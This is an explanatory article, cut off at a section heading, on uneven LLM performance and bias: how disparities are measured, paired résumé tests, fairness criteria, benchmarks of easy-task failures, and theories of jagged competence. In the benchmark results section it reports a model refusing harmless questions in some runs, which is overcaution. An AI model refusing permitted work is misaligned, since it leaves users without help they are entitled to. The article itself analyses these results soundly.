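# Uneven performance and bias in large language models across tasks and populations

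## What uneven performance and bias mean and how they are measured

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Their performance is uneven across tasks and users. A model that solves graduate-level science problems can fail at a basic task, and two people with the same problem can get answers of different quality because of the language they write in, their accent or the name on their account. Organisations also use these models to make decisions about people, such as which job applicants to call back, and a name or group label can change the decision.

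### How developers build a model and score it

During pretraining, one stage of building a language model, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). What the resulting "base model" can do depends heavily on what the text contained. Most developers draw at least partly on web crawls that overlap with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this archive leans strongly towards English, and that developers' filters for "high-quality" pages tend to remove minority dialects and small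 languages.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human raters who compare two answers, or from an automatic check for tasks that allow one, such as mathematics and programming. Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was pretrained on large, diverse datasets and then underwent substantial post-training. The people who rate answers are seldom a representative sample of any population. In OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected training conversations and ratings from over 13,000 people, 89% of the contributors were men and the median age was 26.

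*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less frequent after reinforcement learning across the models and tasks compared. In one example, GPT-4o-mini was asked what "44:4" is. Before reinforcement learning, it told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants, and a user named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterward, it told both of them that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. One pair of answers proves very little, since replies vary from run to run.

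Researchers measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark stands in for an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as legal reasoning. Its construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, called for better practice on construct validity. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recounts that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored around the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, yet models of that kind often invented citations when lawyers asked about obscure or local jurisdictions. The exam score was a sound measure of general legal reasoning, but not of the knowledge of rare facts that the lawyers needed.

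A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test. A cover letter or a piece of advice has no answer key, so researchers often give the marking to an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers or picks the better of two. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers with verdicts from human experts, the judges matched the experts about 79% to 85% of the time. Some of that is luck, so the study also used Cohen's kappa,

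κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Luck probably does not explain the whole drop: the raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, and in a plain two-way choice with balanced labels, 85% agreement would give 0.70. On JudgeBench, a benchmark where one answer is objectively correct, the judges differed far more from each other. Fifteen of the 21 had a higher kappa there than on MT-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875. The other six did worse, among them GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which fell from 0.451 to 0.309.

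A judge can also be consistent but biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but its choices between the first and second answers shown were 12.5 percentage points from an even split. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 0.2. Researchers can largely cancel this position bias by showing every pair in both orders. Judges' preference for longer answers, an older complaint, has mostly disappeared. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of the 21 judges, at least under the one scoring instruction they used.

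In studies of bias, a judge model's ratings may also differ from those of people in the groups concerned. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate harmful stereotypes and compared its ratings with those of human raters. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. A finding of little racial stereotyping from such a judge is therefore weaker evidence than a finding of little gender stereotyping.

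### Uneven across tasks, uneven across people

Unevenness across tasks is variation in what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current capabilities "jagged" because systems excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Success on hard tasks therefore does not predict success on easy ones, whereas for a person it roughly would. A model may also succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time, so some evaluators report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

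Performance is uneven across people when the task is the same, or nearly the same, but the result depends on who is asking or being discussed. A disparity is a measured difference of this sort between groups of people, in accuracy, quality, refusals or decisions. In practice, unevenness across people overlaps with unevenness across tasks. Badhe and colleagues collect several such cases, including one in which models do far worse on everyday questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic than on questions about the United States. Someone in Addis Ababa who asks such questions in Amharic is therefore using a language and asking about a subject that the models handle poorly, and the disparity is real even if nothing in the model reacts to who the person is.

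Language models often perform better for some people than for others because their inputs differ. One person may type in standard English while another types in Swahili or a dialect, or speaks with an accent that was rare in the training recordings. The resulting disparity can occur even when the model has no information about the person.

A model may also have a user profile, which is the information it has received, stored or inferred about the user. ChatGPT can store a name that a user mentions in passing, and Inflection's chatbot Pi prompts every user for one. Users can also write a few lines about themselves, which the software places before each conversation. In the version that Eloundou and colleagues published, those lines come with an instruction to the model that describes the profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests. The model can therefore receive different text for two users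 who type the same words.

Bias can also affect a third person whom the model assesses, such as an applicant, patient, or borrower, who may never see the conversation. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards the user "first-person" and fairness towards people under assessment "third-person". They note that most earlier research dealt with third-person fairness, although ordinary users are more likely to write their own résumé than to screen other people's. Some requests involve both kinds. For example, if Lakisha asks a chatbot to help with a reference letter for Emily, bias could affect either of them.

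Researchers distinguish quality-of-service harms, where one group gets worse help; allocational harms, where jobs, credit or care are distributed unequally between groups; and representational harms, where a model stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. The same source of bias can lead to different harms. If a model has stored a user's name, it might give a woman a simpler explanation than it gives a man, which is worse service if she wanted the full one, or it might suggest nursing to her and medicine to him, which is a stereotype. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) separates unequal performance from representational harm because unequal results and biased associations require different measurements. One harm can also lead to another, as worse help with work may lead to lower pay.

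*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines fairness of capability as performance that is equal across groups "or justifiably different", which leaves much room for disagreement about what is justified. Someone could argue that weaker answers are justified for a while in a language with very little digital text. A speaker of that language who relies on the model for medical information may disagree.

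### How an average hides a group

Suppose 90% of a model's users get correct answers 95% of the time, and the other 10% get them 75% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93%, which hides the fact that people in the smaller group see errors five times as often. This is a bigger problem when a developer uses the average to decide whether a new version is an improvement. If accuracy rises to 97% for the large group and falls to 70% for the small group, the average rises to 94.3%.

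The usual remedy is to report the model's lowest score for any group, called the worst-group score, alongside the average. In the original example, the worst-group score is 75%. Researchers also use a macro-average, which counts each group equally regardless of size and would be 85% here.

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) measured speech recognition errors on 26,417 recordings of speakers from different ethnic groups. The word error rate, roughly the share of words that a system gets wrong, was 21.6% overall, 13.7% for Asian speakers and 27.2% for Black speakers. After heavy pruning, which cuts parts out of a model to make it smaller and cheaper, the rate rose to 37.6% overall, 26.5% for Asian speakers and 51.0% for Black speakers.

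Whether pruning made the disparity worse depends on the measure. The gap grew from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, but the ratio fell slightly, from about 2.0 to 1.9, because errors rose for everyone. The study gives both figures and uses worst-group error as its main measure, which seems sensible because a transcript with half its words wrong is useless to the speaker, however accurate other people's transcripts are.

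Splitting results by group can still hide poor performance in subgroups. Badhe and colleagues cite medical imaging, where a system with high overall accuracy can consistently miss a rare and aggressive type of cancer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model can match a country's overall answers to opinion surveys while misrepresenting a group within it, and that success for age and for gender separately does not guarantee success for young women. However, each further split leaves fewer people in each group, and a group with only a handful of people may score worst by luck. Scores for small groups therefore need error margins.

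### The paired test

The speech figures compare people who may differ in their microphones and word choice as well as their accents. To find out whether one trait changes a model's output, researchers use a paired test, in which they change only that trait, such as a name, and compare the outputs. The idea comes from labour economics, where Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004 that fictitious applications with names like Emily or Greg drew 50% more callbacks from American employers than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

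Suppose a model screens 1,000 pairs of résumés, answering yes or no to each résumé. The résumés in each pair are identical except for the name, which suggests group A on one and group B on the other.

| | B gets yes | B gets no |
|---|---|---|
| **A gets yes** | 500 | 60 |
| **A gets no** | 30 | 410 |

Group A gets a yes in 560 cases and group B in 530, so the gap is 3 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 90 pairs in which the two résumés got different answers, 60 of which favour A and 30 of which favour B. In the other 910 pairs, both résumés got the same answer.

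Could 60 against 30 be chance? If the model had no tilt towards either group, each of those 90 pairs would be like a coin toss, and one would expect a split somewhere near 45 to 45. McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from even. With b pairs favouring only A and c favouring only B, it is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|60 − 30| − 1)² / 90 = 841 / 90 ≈ 9.3.

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If there were no tilt, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of experiments, so 3.84 is the usual threshold. The value here, 9.3, is well above that, so chance is a poor explanation for the tilt.

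*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test with 24,024 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 points and a statistic of about 186. For GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, the counts were 871 and 904, and the statistic was about 0.6. By this test the newer model has no racial tilt, but an average gap of zero is compatible with a lot of arbitrary treatment. The newer model's answer changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, against 1,396 for the older model. Random sampling was turned off, so most of those changes presumably come from the names themselves, with some names helping and others hurting and the effects cancelling out across the two groups.

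A large sample also makes small gaps detectable, and a study that runs many tests will find some statistically significant gaps by chance. Two of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested had gaps of about 0.4 points that were significant only before the researchers corrected for the number of models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and varied only names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Results also depend on how the question is asked. In the same experiment, asking a model to rate candidates rather than rank them changed the results about as much as the names did.

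Testing open-ended chat takes more repetition, because there are no yes-or-no answers to count and the same prompt can produce different replies. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a request for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of teaching and engineering projects shifted with the user's name, but the difference between names vanished when the researchers replaced "5" with "some". A result from one prompt is very weak evidence, so this kind of study samples many replies to many prompts.

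### When a set of decisions counts as fair

When a model makes decisions, researchers commonly check it against one of several criteria. Equal selection rates mean the model picks the same share of people from each group. Equal error rates mean it makes mistakes, such as passing over a qualified person, equally often for each group. Equal calibration means a given score or stated confidence corresponds to the same chance of being right in every group. A model generally cannot satisfy all of these criteria when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs.

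Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, apply the first two criteria to pairs of résumés. If two candidates are equally qualified, each group should win about half the time. If one is better qualified, the model should choose that one, and its error rate should not depend on which group the better candidate belongs to. They argue that fairness and competence are separate properties. A coin toss selects both groups equally but picks the worse candidate half the time. A model may also be very good at identifying the better candidate and still favour one group when the candidates are equal. The usual paired test changes only a name, so it covers only equally qualified candidates.

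### What a paired test cannot show

People from different groups write in different styles and ask about different things. A test that changes only the name on an otherwise identical message misses these differences, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. They found that answers were equally good for male and female names, and for all four racial groups. This is evidence that the name alone had little effect on answer quality in those models, but it does not show whether the actual users in those groups were served equally well. Finding that out requires comparing real messages from real users, who differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a gap.

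Names used to signal race in bias tests can also signal class. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, cites research finding that, within a racial group, Americans perceive the names highly educated mothers choose as less strongly racial than the names less educated mothers choose. A name may also hint at region or at when a family immigrated. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested how four models perceive names. All four identified the intended race every time, but their judgments of status differed. One rated 93% of the Black-sounding names as lower in status, while Qwen, a Chinese model, rated none of them that way. The same list of names may therefore test for race and class together in one model and for something closer to race alone in another. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary race while holding perceived status fixed.

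## Failures on easy tasks by models that solve hard ones

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) showed that models from several companies cannot reliably count coffee mugs in a picture. The models had to count the mugs at the front that had no steam rising from them, and the correct answer was four.

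The use of "jagged" for this kind of profile goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly gave consultants no AI, GPT-4 (then OpenAI's strongest model), or GPT-4 with a short training in how to use it. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. On a business case chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting, so the consultants had little warning that GPT-4 would do badly on the business case. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for the models themselves.

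GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the 2023 results no longer show what a current model can do for a consultant. The best recent measurement of this unevenness is Humanity's First Exam, a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute.

### How the exam chose its questions

Kelly and colleagues started from posts on X and Reddit showing elementary mistakes by newly released models. From these posts and other lists of failures, they identified 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, reordering letters and following a drawn arrow, and wrote new questions for each. In May and June 2026, they tested the questions on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that each question was easy to explain and needed no expertise, and that a failure by a leading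 model would look absurd. This left 321 questions.

The researchers then wrote four variants of each question, changing the names, the order of the clauses or the appearance of the picture but keeping the skill and the difficulty the same. In one family, the original question asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture, and a variant asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. At least one model, this time from a panel of seven, also had to answer each variant wrongly. The researchers could not find four such variants for six of the questions, so 315 families remained.

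Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, without calculators or web search. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the original, and another 115 because an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults. They cut one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four questions. Of the 544 questions, 316 include a picture.

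Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each question six times, without tools, which gave 3,264 answers per model. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared these with the reference answers. Judging them is much easier than judging an essay, because most are a number or a short list. A second model rechecked the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right.

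### One try, four tries and sixteen tries

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the chance that a single try is right. If a model answers a question correctly in c of n runs, then

pass@1 = c / n.

Two further scores describe what happens over four tries. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the four is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are:

pass@4 = 1 − C(n − c, 4) / C(n, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(n, 4)

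Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose a model gets a question right in five out of six runs. Its pass@1 is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include at least three correct ones. Its pass^4 is only 33%, because 5 of the C(6, 4) = 15 possible sets of four runs are all correct.

Family pass^4 extends this to all four questions in a family by multiplying their pass^4 scores. This gives the chance that all 16 answers, four to each question, are right. In the example, the family would score 33% even if the model answered the other three questions correctly every time. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the family reliability gap.

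### Near-perfect on one try

The table gives the scores of seven of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning setting tested.

| Model | One try right (pass@1) | Four of four right (pass^4) | All 16 right (family pass^4) | Family reliability gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 7.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
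| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 36.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 80.1 |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. Across all 18 models, the drop ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points, and small differences between models on a single try became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right. Part of that gap came from refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer these harmless questions in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its score by 4.4 points because one bad answer fails the whole family.

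A fall from 97% to 86% is actually smaller than one might expect. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent of each other, like rolls of a die, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be

0.97^16 ≈ 0.61.

The best models do far better than 61%, so their errors must cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fall mostly on the same questions each time. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try, 97.5% on all four of four tries, and 97.9% on at least one of the four. These rates can be so close only if the model gets nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time, so asking it again will rarely help. Retries are more useful with GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, which answered 74.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 85.4% at least once in four tries.

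The errors cluster much less by skill. Gemini 4 Carbon got four out of four on 93.8% of questions. If its results on the four questions in a family were independent, it would pass 0.938^4, or 77.4%, of families, and it passed 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. Several models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of a possible 108 on that variant, and 11 in total on the other three questions.

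A model may answer three questions of the same kind perfectly yet fail every time on a fourth that looks no harder. Checking a skill with one or two examples can therefore easily mislead a tester.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because family pass@4 was at least 99.3% for the top 12. This conclusion seems too generous. That score requires only one correct answer among the four questions, so a model that always fails one question and always passes the others still gets 100%. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on family pass^4 came from questions that the model got wrong in all six runs, though the model may still have the skill in some general sense.

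### Did the selection create the failures?

Every question is in the exam because some model got it wrong. The exam therefore cannot measure how often models fail on the simple questions people ordinarily ask, and the everyday error rate of the best models is probably lower than the 2% to 4% they show here. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the exam as a test of reliability on tasks chosen to expose blind spots.

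The selection also complicates comparisons over time. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to help screen the questions, and its family pass^4 is 51.7%, against 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Progress has surely been fast, but part of that 41-point difference may come from the researchers' search for questions that GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries failed.

The objection is weaker for the 18 models in the main results. Sixteen of them came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so nobody had picked the questions to defeat them, though their answers did inform the later audit and the choice of which variant to cut. Selecting questions against older models also cannot by itself make a newer one fail an easy question six times out of six. The exam shows that such questions exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

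Despite its name, the exam does not show that people are more consistent than the best models. On the original questions that survived the screening, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the one-try scores of the top twelve models, even though the researchers had already removed the questions that people found hard. Nobody asked the same person to answer 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with family pass^4. If human errors at that rate were independent, a person would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, though, and people would avoid some of them with a calculator or a second look.

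There is stronger evidence that people and models fail at different things. People scored lowest on mathematical and symbol-handling questions, at 76%, and highest on vision questions, at 84%. Models scored 98% on the mathematical and symbol-handling questions and 83% on the vision questions. Across 19 narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models.

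The human figures cover all 315 candidate questions, while the model figures cover only the 136 in the final set, and the researchers wrote all the questions to make models fail. Kelly and colleagues therefore compare only the order of the categories, not the levels. The five models used in the screening showed the same order on all 315 questions, which makes it less likely that the mismatch between the two sets produced the reversal. Within the final set, models did no better on the questions that all four people had solved. They were right on 89% of single tries at those questions and on 93% at questions that one of the four had missed.

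### Pictures, and the limits of extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in an image in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Many of these answers were nearly right, and more than half of the counting errors were off by one. One of the tested models also served as the judge that assigned the causes, but a second judge model from another company attributed 72% to visual perception.

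Part of the 73% reflects the exam's make-up, since 58% of its questions have pictures. Still, the top nine models passed 83% to 97% of text-only families on all 16 tries, compared with 64% to 89% of families with pictures. The drop was 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46 points for Claude Fable 5.1, which was released earlier.

Having a reasoning model spend more effort on an answer helps a great deal with text but very little with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbol-handling questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Across all 18 models, the gain on counting objects averaged 1.9 points. A little reasoning often gave most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0% of families with reasoning switched off, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high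 effort, while Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing beyond low effort. Reasoning presumably catches procedural mistakes but cannot recover a detail that the model misread.

The models in this exam had to answer without tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models that could run code and inspect images more closely, giving them 161 questions about scientific images three times each. These questions are harder, and the models still differed in consistency. Many solved a similar number of tasks at least once, but the top scorers repeated their successes far more often. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks, or 64%. More inspection did not reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

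*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short text questions that tempt a reader to give a stock answer. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car when the agency is across the street. In this March 2026 test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, was right 80.3% of the time and got 74% of the questions right on every run. Extended reasoning raised the overall scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about 3 points, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics questions by 26.7 points.

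That loss is weak evidence that reasoning does harm, because each category has only five questions. Tang also describes ten runs per question but counts 300 answers per model, which would be three runs. If so, 26.7 points is only four answers out of fifteen. There was also no formal human baseline. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, but current models still make this kind of mistake. In 8% of the wrong answers in the Google exam, a current model solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail the researchers had changed.

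### Telling the time

Reading a clock with hands has become the standard example of an easy task that models fail while solving hard ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasts this failure with the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level in 2025. The main test is ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025 with 180 clock designs and 720 questions. At launch, the best of eleven models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people.

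Scores have risen quickly since. According to Stanford HAI, GPT-5.4 reached 50.6% in March 2026, compared with 90.1% for people. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, a September newsletter post (Illingworth, 2026), put the best score at 66.7%. The gap between the best model and people therefore shrank from about 76 points to about 23 in a year, and the 13% figure no longer describes current models.

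When models misread a clock, they also tend to be wrong by much more than people are. In the results that Stanford HAI reported in March, the median error in misread times was between one and three hours, depending on the model, compared with three minutes for people.

Models' scores on clock reading also depend heavily on which clocks the test uses. When ClockBench was released, the technology news site The Decoder pointed out that GPT-4o had scored 54.8% a year earlier on a different set of tasks that included clocks and gauges. Scores at ClockBench's launch were far lower because the test was harder, and they do not mean that models had got worse.

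### Strong models that pass different tasks

If ability ran along a single scale, a stronger model would pass every task that a weaker one passes, and more. Maloo (2026) checked this in *KWBench* on 223 tasks from professional work, such as judging an acquisition offer or drafting a performance plan for a difficult employee. The tasks are difficult because each contains a catch that an experienced practitioner should notice but the instructions do not mention. For example, a buyer who demands an answer within 48 hours may well believe the company is worth more than the offer. A model scores zero on a task if it misses any essential point, even if its memo is polished.

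The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 61 tasks, and GPT-5.4 came second with 47. Together they passed 82 different tasks, but only 26 of these (32%) were passed by both. If a single scale of difficulty applied to both models, Claude would have passed all 47 of the tasks that GPT-5.4 passed, an overlap of 77%. They shared more tasks than the roughly 13 expected by chance if their passes were unrelated (61 × 47 / 223), but GPT-5.4 still passed 21 tasks that Claude failed. Among the top eight models, 44 tasks were passed by exactly one model and only two by all eight.

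Some of this scatter is probably run-to-run noise, and Maloo accepts that a single scale plus such noise could explain part of the mismatch. Maloo ran every model three times and reported its best run, which may be better than its typical performance. Comparing two runs of the same model in the same way would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. The results also call for caution because one LLM judge did all the marking, no human experts took the test, and the models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

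Even so, average scores are a poor guide to choosing between two models for a particular job. Together, the top eight models passed 113 of the 223 tasks, nearly twice as many as the best model alone. Maloo takes this as a reason to send different tasks to different models. But getting the full benefit would require knowing in advance which model will find the catch in a task, and the failed memos often look as competent as the good ones.

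## Why competence varies from task to task

Researchers often give four explanations for why models do well on some tasks and badly on others. Training data may cover some subjects densely and others barely. Developers may have concentrated reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code. Models may get poor information from images. They may also generalise worse than people, so learning one task helps them less with the next. A single failure could have more than one of these causes.

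### Gaps between known points

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the coverage explanation. It places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together, and gives each task a number as its correct answer. The AI knows the answer at random points along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between these points, the correct answer follows a random walk, so its change over a distance d has variance s²d. When s² is large, a small change in the question can change the answer a lot. Gans sets s² to 1, which only fixes the units.

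The AI's best guess for a task in a gap is a straight line between the known answers on either side. In a gap of length L, at distance d from one end, the variance of its error is

s² d(L − d) / L.

This is zero at the known points and s²L/4 in the middle. Averaged over the whole gap, it is

s² (L/2 − L/3) = s²L/6.

The average gap has length 1/λ, so one might expect an average error variance of s²/(6λ). But a random task is likelier to fall in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, and the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. When the known points lie at random, the effect is stronger. The gap around a random task has a mean length of 2/λ, so a user meets an average error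 variance of

(s²/6) × (2/λ) = s²/(3λ),

twice what the average gap suggests. A benchmark with one question per gap would therefore report half the error that users experience. With evenly spaced points there would be no such penalty.

The doubling also depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. People probably ask most about the subjects they write most about, so a typical user's questions may fall in well-covered areas more often than an even spread would imply. For someone whose questions mostly fall in sparse areas, the average would be too optimistic.

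Gans treats a larger or better-trained AI as one with a higher λ. Doubling λ halves the average error variance, and no task gets worse. The long gaps shrink too, but they remain just as long relative to the average gap. The model therefore predicts that scale makes serious failures rarer without making the profile any smoother. It also predicts that new training data would help most in the longest gaps. Halving a gap reduces the average error in proportion to the square of the gap's length, so a new point in an 8-metre gap reduces it 16 times as much as one in a 2-metre gap. A benchmark with one question per gap would score both improvements equally.

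Users who cannot see the gaps must rely on the AI for everything or for nothing. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1, and the value falls steadily as the error variance rises, reaching zero at some level q. Using the AI for everything then breaks even when q = s²/(3λ). At that point, Gans's formulas imply that nearly two-fifths of the answers do more harm than good. A user who could see the error variance would skip those tasks and gain about 0.34 per task on average, compared with zero for a user who can't. This advantage shrinks as the AI improves, because there are fewer bad answers to avoid.

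These results follow from assumptions and are not measurements of any real system. In the theory, expected error changes gradually along the line, which fits poorly with the finding in Humanity's First Exam that language models often passed three variants of a question and failed the fourth. Questions that look alike to people may lie far apart for a language model, but until someone can measure that distance independently, the theory can be made to fit almost any failure.

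### An experiment with two known layers

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on a game with an exact correct answer for every input. On each board, four weights land one after another in five slots. The first layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The second layer uses only the sum in slot 1. A sum of 12 or less turns a hidden switch off, a sum of 24 or more turns it on, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the probabilities that the next board will be low, middle or high in slot 1. The networks saw the weights and learned to predict the next board's category without being told about the sums or the switch.

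Tsiokos then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the sums from the networks' internal states. For slot 1, the probe was right on 97% to 98% of boards, up from 26% to 37% before the networks were trained. For the other four slots, which the prediction never needs, accuracy fell from 24% to 37% before training to 5% to 10% after. A more flexible probe could still read those slots about 38% of the time, so the networks had not simply discarded the information. In another version of the game that used all five sums, all five became readable.

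On ordinary sequences, the networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, less than a fortieth of the error of a predictor that knows the current board but ignores earlier ones. But on the worst of 576 sequences built as tests, they put about 25 percentage points of probability on the wrong outcomes, which is as bad as having the switch in the wrong position.

To locate the failures, Tsiokos tested three later networks on all 24,435 possible boards. The networks misclassified 58, 328 and 87 boards, and 433 of these 473 errors were on boards with sums within one unit of the cutoffs at 12 and 24. Fewer than 4% of boards are that close to a cutoff. An adding error of one unit doesn't affect the category at a sum of 18, but it changes the category at 12. This may explain better than Gans's account why two similar questions can have such different results.

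Extra training on boards near the cutoffs did not reliably fix the misreads. Tsiokos also ran comparisons that changed one thing at a time. Each cell below gives the number of misread boards for three networks with different random starting points.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the network's own learned sums into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Supply exact sums as separate on/off signals instead of numbers | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |
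| Train on the true probabilities instead of sampled outcomes | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |

A network can therefore compute something fairly well but not use it, or receive exact information in a form it handles badly. Further training can also destroy a skill. Tsiokos took networks that added perfectly on all 1,555 test sequences and trained them on the prediction alone. After one update, the networks got 393, 5 and 518 sequences right, but much smaller updates did far less damage.

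The training boards were the same within each comparison, so gaps in coverage cannot explain these differences. But the networks had only about 40,000 adjustable parameters, and Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 long-sequence failures he examined in detail. It is not yet known whether large language models fail for the same reasons.

### Rewards that a program can check

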